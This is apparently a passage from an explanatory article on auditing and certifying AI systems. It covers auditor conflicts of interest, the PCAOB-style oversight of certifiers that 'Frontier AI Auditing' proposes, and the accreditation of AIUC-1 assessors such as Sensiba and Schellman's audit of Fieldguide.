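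*Frontier AI Auditing* doesn't settle on a payment system but calls for alternatives to be explored urgently. In the meantime, it recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. It also proposes standard contract terms to stop companies shopping around for a favourable auditor.

### Checking the certifier

Other fields also have bodies that check their auditors. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit US public companies. The AICPA runs a peer review programme for accounting firms, and the Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA's Peer Review Board has issued guidance on finding problems in SOC 2 engagements. Accreditation bodies oversee certifiers of management systems and assess one another under international agreements.

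AI certification already has parts of this structure. The US accreditation body ANAB accredited Sensiba in May 2025 to certify companies against ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation. In November 2026, Sensiba (2026) announced that it had also become a fully accredited assessor for AIUC-1. ANAB has examined how Sensiba reviews a company's management of AI, but its accreditation doesn't show that anyone has examined AIUC's technical tests.

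The layers can also overlap. Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to audit firms, obtained an AIUC-1 certificate in May after an audit by Schellman (Fieldguide, 2026). If an audit firm used those agents to assess another vendor for AIUC-1, it would be relying on AIUC's tests of the agents while helping AIUC decide whether to certify that vendor's product.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB. Its standards would need final government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The paper also asks companies, insurers, investors and philanthropists to fund public assessments of audit quality.

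To be useful for certificates like the shop's, such a body would have to look at transcripts as well as procedures. It could apply the clean-sample rule to the certifier as a whole by re-grading a random sample of verdicts from all the batches the certifier had accepted that year. It would need to pay its reviewers with money the certifier doesn't control.
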